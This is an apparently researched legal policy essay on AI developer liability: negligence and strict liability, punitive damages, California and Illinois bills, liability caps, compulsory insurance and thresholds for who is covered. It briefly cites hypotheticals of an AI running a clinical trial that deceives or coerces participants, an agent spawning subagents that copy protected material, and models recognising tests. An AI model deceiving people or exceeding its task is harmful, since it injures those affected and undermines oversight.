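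Developers sometimes know more than anyone else about their models' capabilities. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber capability. A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. After such an announcement, a developer could hardly claim that nobody had foreseen the misuse. A duty of care should also cover dangers that reasonable testing would have found, because developers would have a reason to test less if only known dangers counted.

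### How much a court has to know

| Liability rule | What the court has to know about the technology |
|---|---|
| Negligence | Which precautions were available, what they cost and how much harm they would have prevented |
| Strict liability | Whether the system caused the harm |
| Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities | How dangerous the activity remains when everyone takes reasonable care, and how common it is |

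Proving negligence takes a lot of evidence, and AI agents can make it harder to collect. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) imagine a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates further agents, which copy protected material on a huge scale. The request was harmless, and the software's independence makes it hard to show that any person foresaw the copying. Mukherjee and Chang suggest that courts examine how the system works, including its safety architecture, as evidence of whether the people behind it took enough care. This would give judges something concrete to examine, but they would also need evidence that the safeguards worked, since a system can have many safeguards that do very little.

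Under strict liability, the developer has to weigh the costs and benefits of precautions itself, which is an advantage because the developer usually knows the technology better than a judge does. Causation can still be hard to prove, especially if several companies' agents were involved.

Strict liability also gives developers a reason to invent precautions. Negligence can make a company adopt an existing precaution, such as a radio on a tug, but gives it little reason to help develop a new one. In the example above, before automated testing exists, a developer would sensibly skip human testing under either rule, and break-ins would cost $1.5 million a year on average. Under negligence, the victims bear that loss, and a developer that invents automated testing then has to spend $400,000 a year on it. Under strict liability, the developer bears the loss, so the same invention saves it $1.1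 million a year.

The main objection to strict liability is that it can make a developer pay for harm it could not reasonably have prevented. A developer may withdraw a useful service if it pays for all the harm but receives only part of the benefit. Schneier on Security accepts that liability could make some AI lawyers and doctors unprofitable, and argues that the law need not accommodate untrustworthy systems. That argument is persuasive if a service does more harm than good, but a useful service can also be unprofitable because most of its benefits go to people other than the developer.

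Limiting strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities saves the court little work, because a judge must decide what reasonable care is before judging how dangerous an activity remains when that care is taken. The activity must also be uncommon, a requirement that Shavell criticizes and that is hard to apply to AI. Many people use chatbots, but only a few companies train frontier models (the most capable models), so the result could depend on which of these the court treats as the activity.

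A legislature that wants strict liability for some AI systems should name the function or the danger in the statute instead of leaving courts to apply this test. Negligence is usually good enough for harms that a known precaution could prevent. The case for strict liability is stronger where the developer controls the system and nobody else can find out what would have made it safer.

### Paying for disasters that did not happen

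Both rules work badly for a disaster larger than the developer's assets and insurance. A company worth $10 billion can lose only $10 billion, whether it causes that much harm or a hundred times more. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes adding punitive damages when an AI system causes modest harm but could have caused harm too large to insure.

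In one of Weil's examples, an AI system running a clinical trial can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives or coerces them, and some become ill. The developer could afford to compensate them. But the incident shows that the system might have done something much worse, and Weil wants the developer to pay for having taken that risk.

Suppose, with invented figures again, that releasing a model creates a 1% chance of an incident costing $5 million and a 1 in 100,000 chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected loss from the disaster is $10 million. A court will probably never collect that after the disaster, so it would have to collect it through punitive damages for the smaller incident. Because that incident has only a 1% chance of happening, the punitive award would have to be $1 billion ($10 million divided by 1%), on top of $5 million in compensation.

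Courts would have trouble making such an award. They normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, a requirement Weil would drop. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court indicated that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and this one would be 200 times. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the case. Supporters can cite *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the Court upheld an award of about 526 times the actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more damage, but that defendant had acted deliberately.

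The award is also extremely sensitive to the chance of disaster, which nobody knows. If that chance were one in a million, the right sum would be $100 million instead of $1 billion. Tran's point about indeterminate risks is much stronger here than it was for break-ins. The proposal also does nothing about a disaster that isn't preceded by smaller incidents.

Weil is right that ordinary damages give developers too little reason to avoid the worst outcomes. A legislature could set a fixed civil penalty for serious near misses and keep the money for the public, so that a single claimant would not receive $1 billion. It would still have to guess the probability of the worst outcomes, but it could revise that guess without waiting for another lawsuit.

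### California's safe harbour

Developers understandably want to know in advance what they have to do, and a compliance safe harbour gives them a list. But the required level of care may then stay where it was when somebody wrote the list, as with the bicycle shop's monthly inspections. If a statute of 1920 had protected every tug that carried a barometer and signal lamps, the *Hooper*'s owner could have won the case without carrying a radio.

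California's SB 813 began as a strong safe harbour. Under the March 2025 version, private organizations chosen by the state's attorney general would have certified AI models and applications. If a certified system injured someone or damaged property, its developer and any company that used it would have had a complete defence unless the misconduct was intentional.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gives the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in its certified self-driving cars and puts them on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not recover damages from the company or the developer. The committee feared a "check-the-box" approach to safety, in which companies would do only what the certificate required. It also expected certifiers to compete for business by lowering their standards.

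To keep up with technology, the draft required certifiers to explain when an update would need a new certificate, and it allowed the attorney general to remove a certifier whose methods had become obsolete. But the defence depended only on whether the system had a certificate at the time of the injury, so the developer had the same protection until somebody withdrew the certificate, however outdated the tests were.

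The bill's author agreed to replace the defence with a presumption that a certified developer had taken due care, which an injured person could rebut with evidence. This was a bigger concession than it sounds, because someone suing for negligence already has to prove carelessness. The presumption would have mattered mainly where a court might otherwise infer carelessness from the accident itself.

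Later versions weakened the protection further. By July 2026, the bill would have created a state commission to write safety standards and review them at least once a year, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Governor Newsom signed a shorter version on September 9. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 1, 2028, to set criteria for recognizing expert auditors, but does not require developers to hire one.

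In a lawsuit over harm from AI, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the new law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". Failing to follow such a standard does not create liability by itself. Hand treated the tug industry's custom in much the same way. The Consumer Attorneys of California had argued in 2025 that courts could already consider good industry standards without a new law, and the final wording largely reflects that view.

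The clause is sensible because an injured person can still show that an audit missed a new danger or that a better test had become available. The rest of the law is less clear. The agency must review its criteria "regularly", but the law sets no deadline, and most of the criteria concern who is fit to be an auditor rather than how safe a model should be. Audits are also voluntary, and an injured person could use an unfavorable one as evidence, so a developer that expects a bad result may choose not to request one.

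### Illinois's proposed shield

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444) protected developers of frontier models from liability for "critical harms" unless they caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The bill defined critical harms as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, from certain weapons or from conduct by an AI system that would be a crime if a person did it.

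To qualify, a developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a report on the results. The protocol had to describe the developer's tests, but the bill did not require the tests to be good. The developer in the earlier example could have published an honest account of weak testing, skipped the $400,000 precaution, and owed nothing for a critical harm, as long as a court considered its conduct merely careless. The RISE Act, a federal bill from 2025, would also have protected developers in return for publishing documents.

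The protection also depended on what the developer did before release. A developer that learned of a cheap new safeguard six months after release would have had no duty under the bill to adopt it, although ignoring a known danger might eventually have counted as reckless.

A new model did not need its own documents if the developer did not reasonably foresee any material difference in capability or risk from a model it had already evaluated. Because the comparison had to be with an evaluated model, a developer could not use a series of small upgrades to avoid evaluation forever. OpenAI's announcement about Astra suggests that the exception would not have covered that release. But a developer that tested less would find fewer differences, and a court would have to decide what the developer should have foreseen.

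The shield covered only the largest harms, so a careless developer could have owed damages if its model helped someone injure 60 people with a chemical weapon, but nothing if the weapon injured 600.

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI backed the bill in April 2026 and Anthropic opposed it. In May OpenAI told the Illinois Senate that it did not support the liability protection and had stayed silent on that part of the bill, according to Capitol Fax's *It’s just a bill* (2026). The bill never reached a vote in the full Senate. The Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). In July Illinois enacted a different bill, SB 315, which both companies had endorsed. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes it as the first US state AI law to require independent audits.

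### The Senate's duty of care

In September 2026, US senators were negotiating a federal duty of care for developers of the most advanced models. Companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing "catastrophic risks". The government could block the release of unsafe models, and companies could challenge that decision in federal court (Rozen, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, 2026). The commerce secretary might also be able to demand proof that a company was taking reasonable precautions (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026).

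The wording "reasonable precautions" can keep up with technology. "Known" risks, the phrase in Rozen's title, would be a poor choice for the statute because it would protect developers that had not looked for risks. Stan (2026) noted in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the negotiators had published no text as of mid-September, so the final wording could have been quite different.

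A duty that only the commerce secretary can enforce does not compensate anyone. The measure would also have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on some of these risks, so the statute would need to specify whether an injured person could still sue, and under which law. It should also specify the legal effect of the government reviewing a model and allowing its release. The company would probably cite that decision as proof of reasonable care, even if a new danger appeared a month later.

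By September 29 the talks had stalled. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the responsible committee, said the committee could not consider a bill until after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). A separate House draft would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

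### Wording that keeps a safe harbour moving

| Condition | Can an injured person argue that the developer owed a newer precaution? |
|---|---|
| The system has a certificate when it causes the harm (SB 813, March 2025) | No, unless the misconduct was intentional |
| A certificate creates a rebuttable presumption of due care (SB 813, May 2025) | Yes, with evidence against the presumption |
| An audit is relevant but not conclusive (SB 813, as signed) | Yes |
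| The developer published its own protocol and followed it before release (SB 3444) | Not for critical harms, unless the developer was at least reckless |

The wording of the signed California law is the best starting point, but a drafter should connect it to what the audit tested. A clause might read:

> Compliance with a current standard is evidence of reasonable care but is not conclusive. It is not evidence of reasonable care towards a danger that the standard did not address if the developer knew of that danger or would have found it by reasonable testing while it controlled the system.

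Suppose the developer of the coding agent passes an audit that covers leaks of customers' data. The agent's next version can break into networks, and a criminal uses it to do so. The audit would help the developer in a lawsuit over leaked data but not in one over the break-in. In the break-in lawsuit, the court would compare the $400,000 cost of testing with the harm that testing could have prevented.

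A standard of care that rises with capability gives developers less certainty than an immunity does. A legislature that wants to offer more certainty could let an audit create a presumption of due care for the capabilities it covered. The presumption should end when the developer makes a material change to the model or learns of a danger the audit missed. A developer that changes its model every week would need frequent audits to keep the presumption, which is affordable only if much of the auditing is automated. Otherwise, the statute would have to define "material change" narrowly enough to exclude routine fixes.

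## Setting caps, insurance duties and size thresholds

A court applying a duty of reasonable care can expect more of a developer this year than last, but it can't raise a $10,000 limit to $20,000. California's 1970 limit on liability for gross negligence by telephone companies therefore lost value whenever prices rose. AI statutes use numbers to limit what a company owes, to set how much insurance it must carry and to decide which companies have duties. The liability caps for ships, aircraft and nuclear reactors are old enough to show what happens to such numbers over time.

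### A cap that falls as the damage rises

Congress passed the Limitation of Liability Act in 1851 to help American shipowners compete with foreign ones, mainly the English. As Stevenson explains in *The Limitation of Liability Act and DIVE BOAT Act's Impacts* (2025), investors hesitated to fund ships because a captain they could not supervise might ruin them. The Act limits an owner's liability to the value of the ship plus its "pending freight" (the voyage's earnings). The limit applies only if the accident happened without the owner's "privity or knowledge", which roughly means that the owner was not personally at fault.

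This formula adjusts well for inflation, since ship prices tend to rise with other prices. But courts use the ship's value after the accident, so a worse wreck means a lower limit. In 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon* spilled nearly 120,000 tons of crude oil into the English Channel. The only thing anyone salvaged was a lifeboat worth $50, and its value became the owner's limit.

In 1935, after a shipowner had limited its liability to $20,000 for 134 deaths (about $150 each), Congress added a minimum of $60 per ton of the ship for deaths and injuries, according to the National Law Review's *You're Gonna Need a Bigger Boat* (2023). Congress raised this to $420 in 1984, roughly matching inflation since 1935. The figure is still $420, according to the U.S. Code's *General limit of liability* and the section after it, but it would need to be about $1,300 today to have kept up with inflation. The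 minimum covers only seagoing vessels and excludes many types, such as fishing boats and barges. For a 100-ton ship, it totals $42,000 regardless of how many people die.

On September 2, 2019, the dive boat *Conception* caught fire off California while its passengers slept below deck, and 34 people died. Within days its owners asked a federal court to limit their liability to the boat's value, which was zero because it was a total loss. The court might have refused, because federal investigators blamed the operator for failing to ensure that the crew patrolled at night. But the case was still going on more than three years later.

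Congress then partly fixed the Act. Since December 2022, the limit has not applied to boats carrying up to 49 passengers on overnight domestic voyages or up to 150 on other trips, or to older wooden boats that carry paying passengers. Insurance Journal (2022) reported that the change was not retroactive, so it did not help the *Conception* families who had inspired it. The new boundary is also strange, because a modern boat carrying 151 passengers on a day trip keeps the limit even though more people could die on it.

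Dive-boat operators now want Congress to restore the limit for day boats. One in Hawaii reported that its premiums rose by $40,000 within weeks, and one in Florida by $160,000. These figures come from the industry's trade association. Some increase was to be expected, because operators now have to insure a risk that passengers and their families used to bear.

### What the Baltimore settlement left untested

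On March 26, 2024, the container ship *Dali* lost power and brought down Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge, killing six construction workers. Its owner, Grace Ocean, and its manager, Synergy Marine, asked a court to limit their liability to about $43.7 million. They valued the ship at $90 million and deducted repair and salvage costs.

In May 2026 they settled with Maryland for $2.25 billion, about 51 times the limit they had claimed, according to the Maryland Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Announces Final Settlement with Owners and Operators* (2026). They also agreed to pay the federal government $101,980,000, almost all of what it had claimed. The trial over the limit was due to start on June 1, but the judge postponed it indefinitely because most of the claims had settled, The Maritime Executive reported in *Dali Civil Trial Delayed to Consider Legal Issue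 After Most Claims Settle* (2026).

The exception for an owner's own fault probably explains much of this. To limit its liability, a shipowner has to prove that it lacked "privity or knowledge", and courts treat a company as knowing what its senior managers know. The Congressional Research Service's *The Baltimore Bridge Collapse and the Limitation of Liability Act of 1851* (2024) describes an earlier case in which a ship destroyed part of a bridge in Tampa Bay and 35 people died. The court refused to limit the owner's liability, partly because the owner had chosen and trained its crew badly. Between 1982 and 1996, courts granted the limit in 17 of 37 cases. With those odds and a loss in the billions, neither side could treat $43.7 million as the likely outcome.

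Insurance seems to have mattered more than the value of the ship. Maryland examined the companies' resources and insurance limits and concluded that $2.25 billion was the most it could get from them.

Other claimants lost because of an old rule that sets no dollar limit. In August 2026, Judge James Bredar dismissed most of the remaining claims for purely economic loss (Simpson, 2026, *Judge Throws Out Bulk of Economic Claims Over Baltimore Bridge Tragedy*). He relied on a 1927 Supreme Court decision that generally bars people from recovering business they lose because somebody else's property is damaged. The city could still sue over its own water main. A drafter who sets a generous cap for AI incidents should therefore check which losses count towards it, since a similar rule could exclude most of the businesses hurt when a payment network is disabled.

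A 2024 bill announced by Rep. Garamendi's office would have raised the liability limit for foreign ships to ten times the value of the ship and its cargo, minus expenses. *Reforming the Limitation Act* (Adams, 2026) proposes requiring foreign ships to carry insurance based on their tonnage. Tonnage is a better basis than value because an accident does not reduce it. A cap based on the market value of an AI model would have the same defect as the 1851 Act, because a developer would probably withdraw a model that had caused a disaster, leaving it worth almost nothing.

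Defenders of the 1851 Act point out that most shipping nations limit shipowners' liability in some way and that repeal would raise premiums. Its critics answer that investors can now protect themselves by forming a corporation and buying insurance, which few could do in 1851. The critics have the better argument about investors. AI developers are already corporations, so their shareholders have this protection without a liability cap.

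### From a fixed sum to an index

The Warsaw Convention of 1929 capped an airline's liability for a passenger's death or injury on an international flight at 125,000 gold francs, about $8,300. According to *In Re Korean Air Lines Disaster of September 1, 1983*, the aim was to help a "fledgling" industry attract capital. In exchange, the airline was liable unless it could show that it had taken the necessary precautions.

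The treaty had no regular way to adjust its liability limit, so countries had to negotiate and ratify a new protocol for each change, as Fox Rothschild's *Airline Liability and Inflation* (2020) explains. The Hague Protocol of 1955 doubled the limit to about $16,600. By 1999, a limit with the same purchasing power would have been roughly $103,000. Airlines flying to and from the United States had meanwhile agreed to a higher limit by contract.

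The Montreal Convention of 1999, which has replaced Warsaw in most countries, sets its liability caps in Special Drawing Rights, a unit the International Monetary Fund defines from several currencies. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, reviews the caps for inflation every five years. A revision takes effect unless a majority of member countries object.

| Year | Sum per passenger for death or injury | Source of the sum |
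|---|---|---|
| 1929 | 125,000 gold francs (about $8,300) | Warsaw Convention |
| 1955 | 250,000 gold francs (about $16,600) | Hague Protocol |
| 1966 | $75,000 | Airlines' agreement for flights to and from the US |
| 1999 | 100,000 SDRs | Montreal Convention |
| 2009 | 113,100 SDRs | Inflation review |
| 2019 | 128,821 SDRs | Inflation review |
| 2024 | 151,880 SDRs (about $202,500) | Inflation review |

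The 2024 increase in the Montreal Convention's liability limits was a 17.9% inflation adjustment, according to Augusta Abogados' *Revision of the limits of liability under the Montreal Convention 1999*, and no country had to ratify it.

The Montreal sum is also no longer a cap. IATA (2024), the airlines' trade association, tells its members that there is no financial limit on liability for a passenger's death or injury. The airline pays up to the SDR figure without proof of fault, and above that figure it must pay unless it shows that it was not negligent. An outdated figure does much less harm than it did under Warsaw, because the passenger may face an argument about negligence but can still recover the whole loss.

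Indexing to prices suits this rule because the sum applies to each passenger. If airlines switch to aircraft with twice as many seats, the amount they owe for a crash roughly doubles without any amendment. A cap on each AI incident would not grow with the number of victims, so a drafter who wants to limit liability should consider a cap per victim.

### Nuclear insurance and the industry pool

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 deals with accidents that no single company could pay for. Private insurers would offer only $60 million of cover for a reactor. Congress required operators of large nuclear plants to buy it, promised up to $500 million more in federal money, and capped liability at the combined $560 million.

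The present system has two layers. The owner of a large plant must buy $500 million of insurance for the site. If an accident costs more, the owner of every large reactor in the country contributes up to about $166 million per reactor, in annual instalments. With about 95 reactors in the pool, the two layers provide roughly $16.3 billion. Beyond that the industry owes nothing, though the Act commits Congress to consider further compensation.

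| Congress acted in | Authority for new plants extended to | Main change to the money |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 1967 | $60 million of insurance and $500 million of federal indemnity |
| 1965 | 1977 | None |
| 1975 | 1987 | Industry pool of $5 million per reactor, gradually replacing the federal money |
| 1988 | 2002 | $63 million per reactor, with an inflation adjustment every five years |
| 2003 | End of 2003 | None |
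| 2005 | 2025 | $95.8 million per reactor |
| 2024 | 2065 | None for accidents at American plants |

The cap has grown about 29-fold since 1957, while consumer prices have risen roughly twelvefold. Most of the growth beyond inflation came from Congress raising the contributions and from more reactors sharing the cost. Congress had regular opportunities to raise the contributions when it renewed the law, but the latest renewal put off the next one for four decades.

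As Stevenson notes, Price-Anderson is like the shipowners' limit in that it protects an industry to encourage investment. But it also guarantees that money will be available after an accident, whereas the *Conception*'s owners could seek to limit their liability to the value of a burnt-out boat. Even so, $16.3 billion may not be enough. Japan's government estimated in 2016 that the Fukushima disaster would cost 21.5 trillion yen, then close to $190 billion, although a large part of that was for decommissioning, which Price-Anderson's public compensation does not cover.

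An AI pool would be harder to build. Five frontier developers contributing $166 million each would raise only $830 million. Nuclear contributions also depend on the number of reactors rather than how dangerous each one is, so the pool shrinks when a plant closes, even if the remaining plants are as dangerous as before. AI developers' contributions would have to depend on something else, such as revenue or the estimated loss from their most capable model.

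### One cap over ten years

Suppose, using invented figures, that in 2027 a legislature caps a developer's liability at $500 million per incident, because experts think that is the most damage a current model could plausibly do. Prices then rise by 3% a year, and the worst plausible loss doubles every two years as models become more capable.

| | 2027 | 2029 | 2033 | 2037 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst plausible loss | $500 million | $1 billion | $4 billion | $16 billion |
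| Fixed cap | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Cap indexed to prices | $500 million | $530 million | $597 million | $672 million |
| Cap tied to the estimated worst loss | $500 million | $1 billion | $4 billion | $16 billion |

By 2037 the fixed cap covers about 3% of the worst loss and the indexed cap about 4%. Indexing preserves the cap's purchasing power, but the worst loss grows because the models become more capable, and consumer price indexes don't measure capability.

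The cap also affects how careful the developer is. Suppose that in 2037 a $50 million safeguard would reduce the chance of the worst loss by one percentage point, which is worth $160 million to society. It would save the developer only $5 million in expected liability under the fixed cap and $6.7 million under the indexed one, so the developer would have no financial reason to buy it. Under the third cap, the developer would save the full $160 million.

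The third cap depends on someone producing an honest estimate. Developers would press for a low one, and nobody can measure the cost of a disaster that has never happened. But an estimate that is always two years out of date would still cover half the worst loss in every later period, whereas the share covered by the other caps keeps falling. The statute could give the job to a regulator, require a new estimate every year, and remove the cap if the regulator misses the deadline. (The developer would then have a reason to want the estimate finished.)

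Raising the cap to $16 billion achieves little if the developer has only $3 billion to lose. Compulsory insurance is the usual remedy.

### When compulsory insurance reduces harm

Insurance ensures that victims get paid, but it can also make the insured company less careful, which is called moral hazard. A duty to insure reduces harm only if the insurer's inspections, pricing and refusals of cover outweigh that effect. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) compares industries where insurers succeeded at this with industries where they failed, and applies the results to frontier AI. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but the company did not fund the research.

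Some studies found that insurance for frequent, minor pollution made companies dirtier, while insurance against catastrophic pollution, such as leaks from storage tanks, seems to have made them safer. One reason for the difference is that an insurer will send engineers to inspect a customer that could cost it hundreds of millions of dollars, but not to inspect thousands of small customers. American Nuclear Insurers, for example, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and charges more for those that score badly.

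Trout compares two kinds of compulsory insurance for AI:

| | Likely to do little | Likely to reduce harm |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few frontier developers |
| What the policy covers | Many ordinary harms, with exclusions allowed | Named catastrophic risks that the insurer may not exclude |
| Amount of cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
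| Who may provide it | Anyone, including the developer's own subsidiary | Only financially strong insurers, and no such subsidiaries |

The last row matters because a large company can often meet a duty to insure by buying a policy from a pure captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. The money then stays within the corporate group, and nobody outside the group examines the risk.

The insurance needed for the better version is in short supply. Insurers told Trout that they might cover a few hundred million dollars for a yearly premium of 6 to 10% of the limit, or $18 million to $30 million on a $300 million policy. Typical cyber insurance costs 0.05 to 0.5% of the limit. Cover much above $500 million would probably not be available. Trout would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. If developers didn't form one, the government could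 force insurance companies to share the risk, much as insurers do for nuclear plants.

A mutual would give each developer a reason to care about its rivals' safety, because each would share the cost of the others' accidents. The mutual could also use its members' engineers, who know far more about the technology than insurers do. But if a mutual had only four or five members, they could agree that an expensive test was unnecessary. Trout recognizes a version of this danger under negligence. Courts in practice compare a company with its competitors, so a single insurer for the whole industry can reduce claims by keeping the industry's usual safety practices undemanding. Strict liability removes that incentive, so compulsory insurance works better with strict liability than with negligence.

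Insurers have priced disasters reasonably well when they had thought about the danger beforehand, as with nuclear accidents, and badly when they had not, as with the attacks of September 11 and long pandemic lockdowns. Insuring frontier AI resembles insuring nuclear power in that there are a few large customers. It also resembles cyber insurance, because the technology changes fast and attracts criminals, whose behaviour an insurer can't control by inspecting the developer. A duty to insure therefore seems more promising for accidents and a developer's own security failures than for deliberate misuse, and it is no substitute for regulating the worst risks.

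Governments would probably have to pay for losses above the insured amount, as in other fields where losses can exceed what private insurance covers. Tran questions whether public money should support private technological risk where the public benefit is less clear than for vaccines or energy. One answer is to make developers pay for the government cover through a levy that rises with the estimated worst loss.

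### Deciding who is covered by counting computation

A duty that applies to "a few frontier developers" needs a test for who they are, and most legislatures have used the amount of computation that went into training a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's legislators first passed a version of the RAISE Act based on $100 million of computing costs, but after amendments that the governor negotiated, the act uses the same two figures as California's law.

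These laws impose safety and reporting duties and do not decide who pays a victim. Someone drafting a liability rule may still be tempted to borrow their thresholds, because a developer can calculate training computation before it releases anything. For many language models the amount is roughly

*C* = 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters (adjustable numbers) that the model uses for each piece of text, and *D* is the number of pieces of text in its training data. DeepSeek's V3 model used 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion pieces, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's figure. In January 2025 the company released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 with comparatively little extra training. It performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and coding tests. GPT-4, from 2023, was much worse at mathematics, but outside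 researchers estimate that it took about 2 × 10^25 operations, which is over the line. No single threshold could have covered R1 and left out GPT-4.

This happens partly because developers keep finding ways to train models with less computation. Epoch AI, a research organization, estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models was halving about every eight months. If that rate continued, the computation needed for a capability that now takes 2 × 10^26 operations would fall to California's threshold after eight months and to the EU's after about three years. Companies can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, a technique called distillation, and get much of the large model's performance with a fraction of the computation.

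A threshold based on training computation also leaves out computation at the time of use. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 10% of attempts, and its user can easily check whether a solution works. In 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. The user can therefore get fairly reliable results from an unreliable model without adding to the training total.

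A revenue threshold has the opposite problem, because inflation and growth gradually bring more companies over a fixed sum whether or not their models are dangerous. It also misses a new company that has raised billions from investors but has few customers. Revenue is a reasonable way to decide which companies can afford paperwork, but a poor measure of how much harm a model can do.

The power to change a threshold matters as much as the threshold. The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold through a delegated act, which is secondary legislation that Parliament and the member states can block. The AI Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold using other criteria, including its benchmark performance and number of users. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the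 definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

### Using capability as the trigger

A statute could instead cover any model that can do a specified dangerous thing, such as breaking into a defended company network without human help. This would cover a small model that becomes dangerous and leave out a large one that does not, but it is difficult to measure whether a model has the specified capability.

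A passing score of 50% would have left out Claude Mythos Preview, which completed the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack in three of ten attempts. But if each attempt independently had a 30% chance of success, an attacker who made ten would succeed at least once about 97% of the time. The statute or its regulator therefore has to choose the passing score and specify how many attempts, how much computing time and which tools the testers may use. It also has to revise those limits as attempts, computing time and tools become cheaper.

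The results can also be wrong in either direction. Testers may miss an ability because they did not give the model the right software or because the model recognized the test. A model trained on similar problems may score higher than its ability warrants. A test also stops being informative once every new model passes it. A developer that runs its own tests has an interest in a low score.

Thresholds work better when they use both computation and capability than when they use either alone. A statute could use a low computation threshold to decide which developers must test their models, and the test results to decide which of them need insurance. A regulator should also be able to require a test of any model below the threshold if there is credible evidence that it has a dangerous ability, which would cover cases like R1.

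A duty to insure has to apply before anything goes wrong, so the developer needs a figure it can check in advance, such as the number of operations used to train the model. Liability is decided after a break-in, when a court can examine what the model did, and the victim shouldn't have to prove how many operations went into training it. Strict liability for break-ins could therefore apply to any system that carried one out without human direction, whatever its size. If a legislature prefers to limit strict liability to large developers, it should state that smaller ones remain liable for negligence, or a court may read the threshold as an exemption.

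## Setting expiry dates, reviews and the reach over state law

Caps, thresholds and immunities go out of date unless somebody changes them, and a drafter can decide in advance who will have to persuade the legislature to act. People harmed by a permanent immunity can end it only by getting a repeal passed, and its beneficiaries can keep it by blocking the bill. A sunset clause, which ends a rule on a set date unless the legislature renews it, shifts the burden to the beneficiaries, who lose the immunity if they can't get a new law passed.

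The effect of a sunset clause depends on how easily the beneficiaries can win a renewal. Suppose reformers have a 10% chance of repealing an immunity in each two-year Congress. A permanent immunity then has a 59% chance of lasting ten years (0.9^5). If the immunity also expires every four years, it needs two renewals to last the decade. If its beneficiaries have a 60% chance of winning each one, the immunity's chance of lasting falls to about 21%. But if they are well organized and win 95% of the time, the chance is 53%, not much lower than the 59% without a sunset clause.

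### The case for temporary law

In *Temporary Legislation* (2007), the legal scholar Jacob Gersen argues that temporary laws are especially useful against newly recognized risks, because legislators know least about a risk when it first appears. A temporary law lets them act anyway and reconsider once they have seen the results. Gersen also doubts that sunset clauses mainly help politicians extract favours from industry at each renewal. An industry will pay less for three years of protection than for permanent protection, so politicians won't necessarily get more in total from repeated renewals.

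One objection to expiry dates is that companies can't plan around a law that may expire. This is a serious problem for a nuclear plant that will run for decades, which is why Price-Anderson's expiry dates applied only to new plants. It is less serious for AI developers, who tend to replace their best models within a year or two. Repeated lobbying over renewals is a bigger problem, because an industry can pay for it more easily than scattered victims can. Legislators may also renew a law out of habit, without checking whether it still makes sense.

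The Internet Tax Freedom Act is a good test of these objections. In 1998 Congress barred states from taxing internet access for three years, with an exception for states that already did so. It also banned taxes that discriminated against online commerce, and set up a commission to study how governments should tax the internet. In 2000 the commission failed to reach the two-thirds majority it needed to make formal recommendations.

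Congress extended the ban anyway, in 2001, 2004 and 2007, and then several times for shorter periods through spending bills. The ban lapsed for about five weeks in 2001 and for thirteen months from November 2003. In February 2016 Congress made it permanent in a law mostly about trade enforcement. The exception for the older state taxes ended in 2020.

The 2004 renewal gave Congress a useful chance to deal with a flaw in the 1998 wording, which had left some states free to tax broadband over telephone lines but not over cable. Expiry dates also gave other senators leverage, and some tried to tie the ban's renewal to a bill that would have let states collect sales tax from distant online retailers. By 2016 the industry was no longer young, but Congress made the ban permanent instead of letting it expire.

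Congress sometimes tightens a law's terms when renewing it. After September 11, it agreed to share insurers' losses from terrorism for three years. It has since renewed the programme four times, while making insurers carry more of the risk. An insurer's deductible rose from 7% of its relevant premiums in 2003 to 20% in 2007, and the federal share of losses above the deductible fell from 90% to 80%. Perhaps Congress bargained harder because federal money was at stake, whereas the tax ban cost the states revenue. An AI immunity would cost future accident victims, who have even less influence at renewal than state governments do.

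A sunset clause therefore guarantees a vote, but legislators may not take it seriously. A drafter can make a serious review more likely by requiring an independent report on claims, injuries and insurance a year before the expiry date. The clause should also apply to protections from liability and not to duties, because if a duty to compensate expired, the burden of lobbying would fall on victims.

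### Bills to end Section 230 on a date

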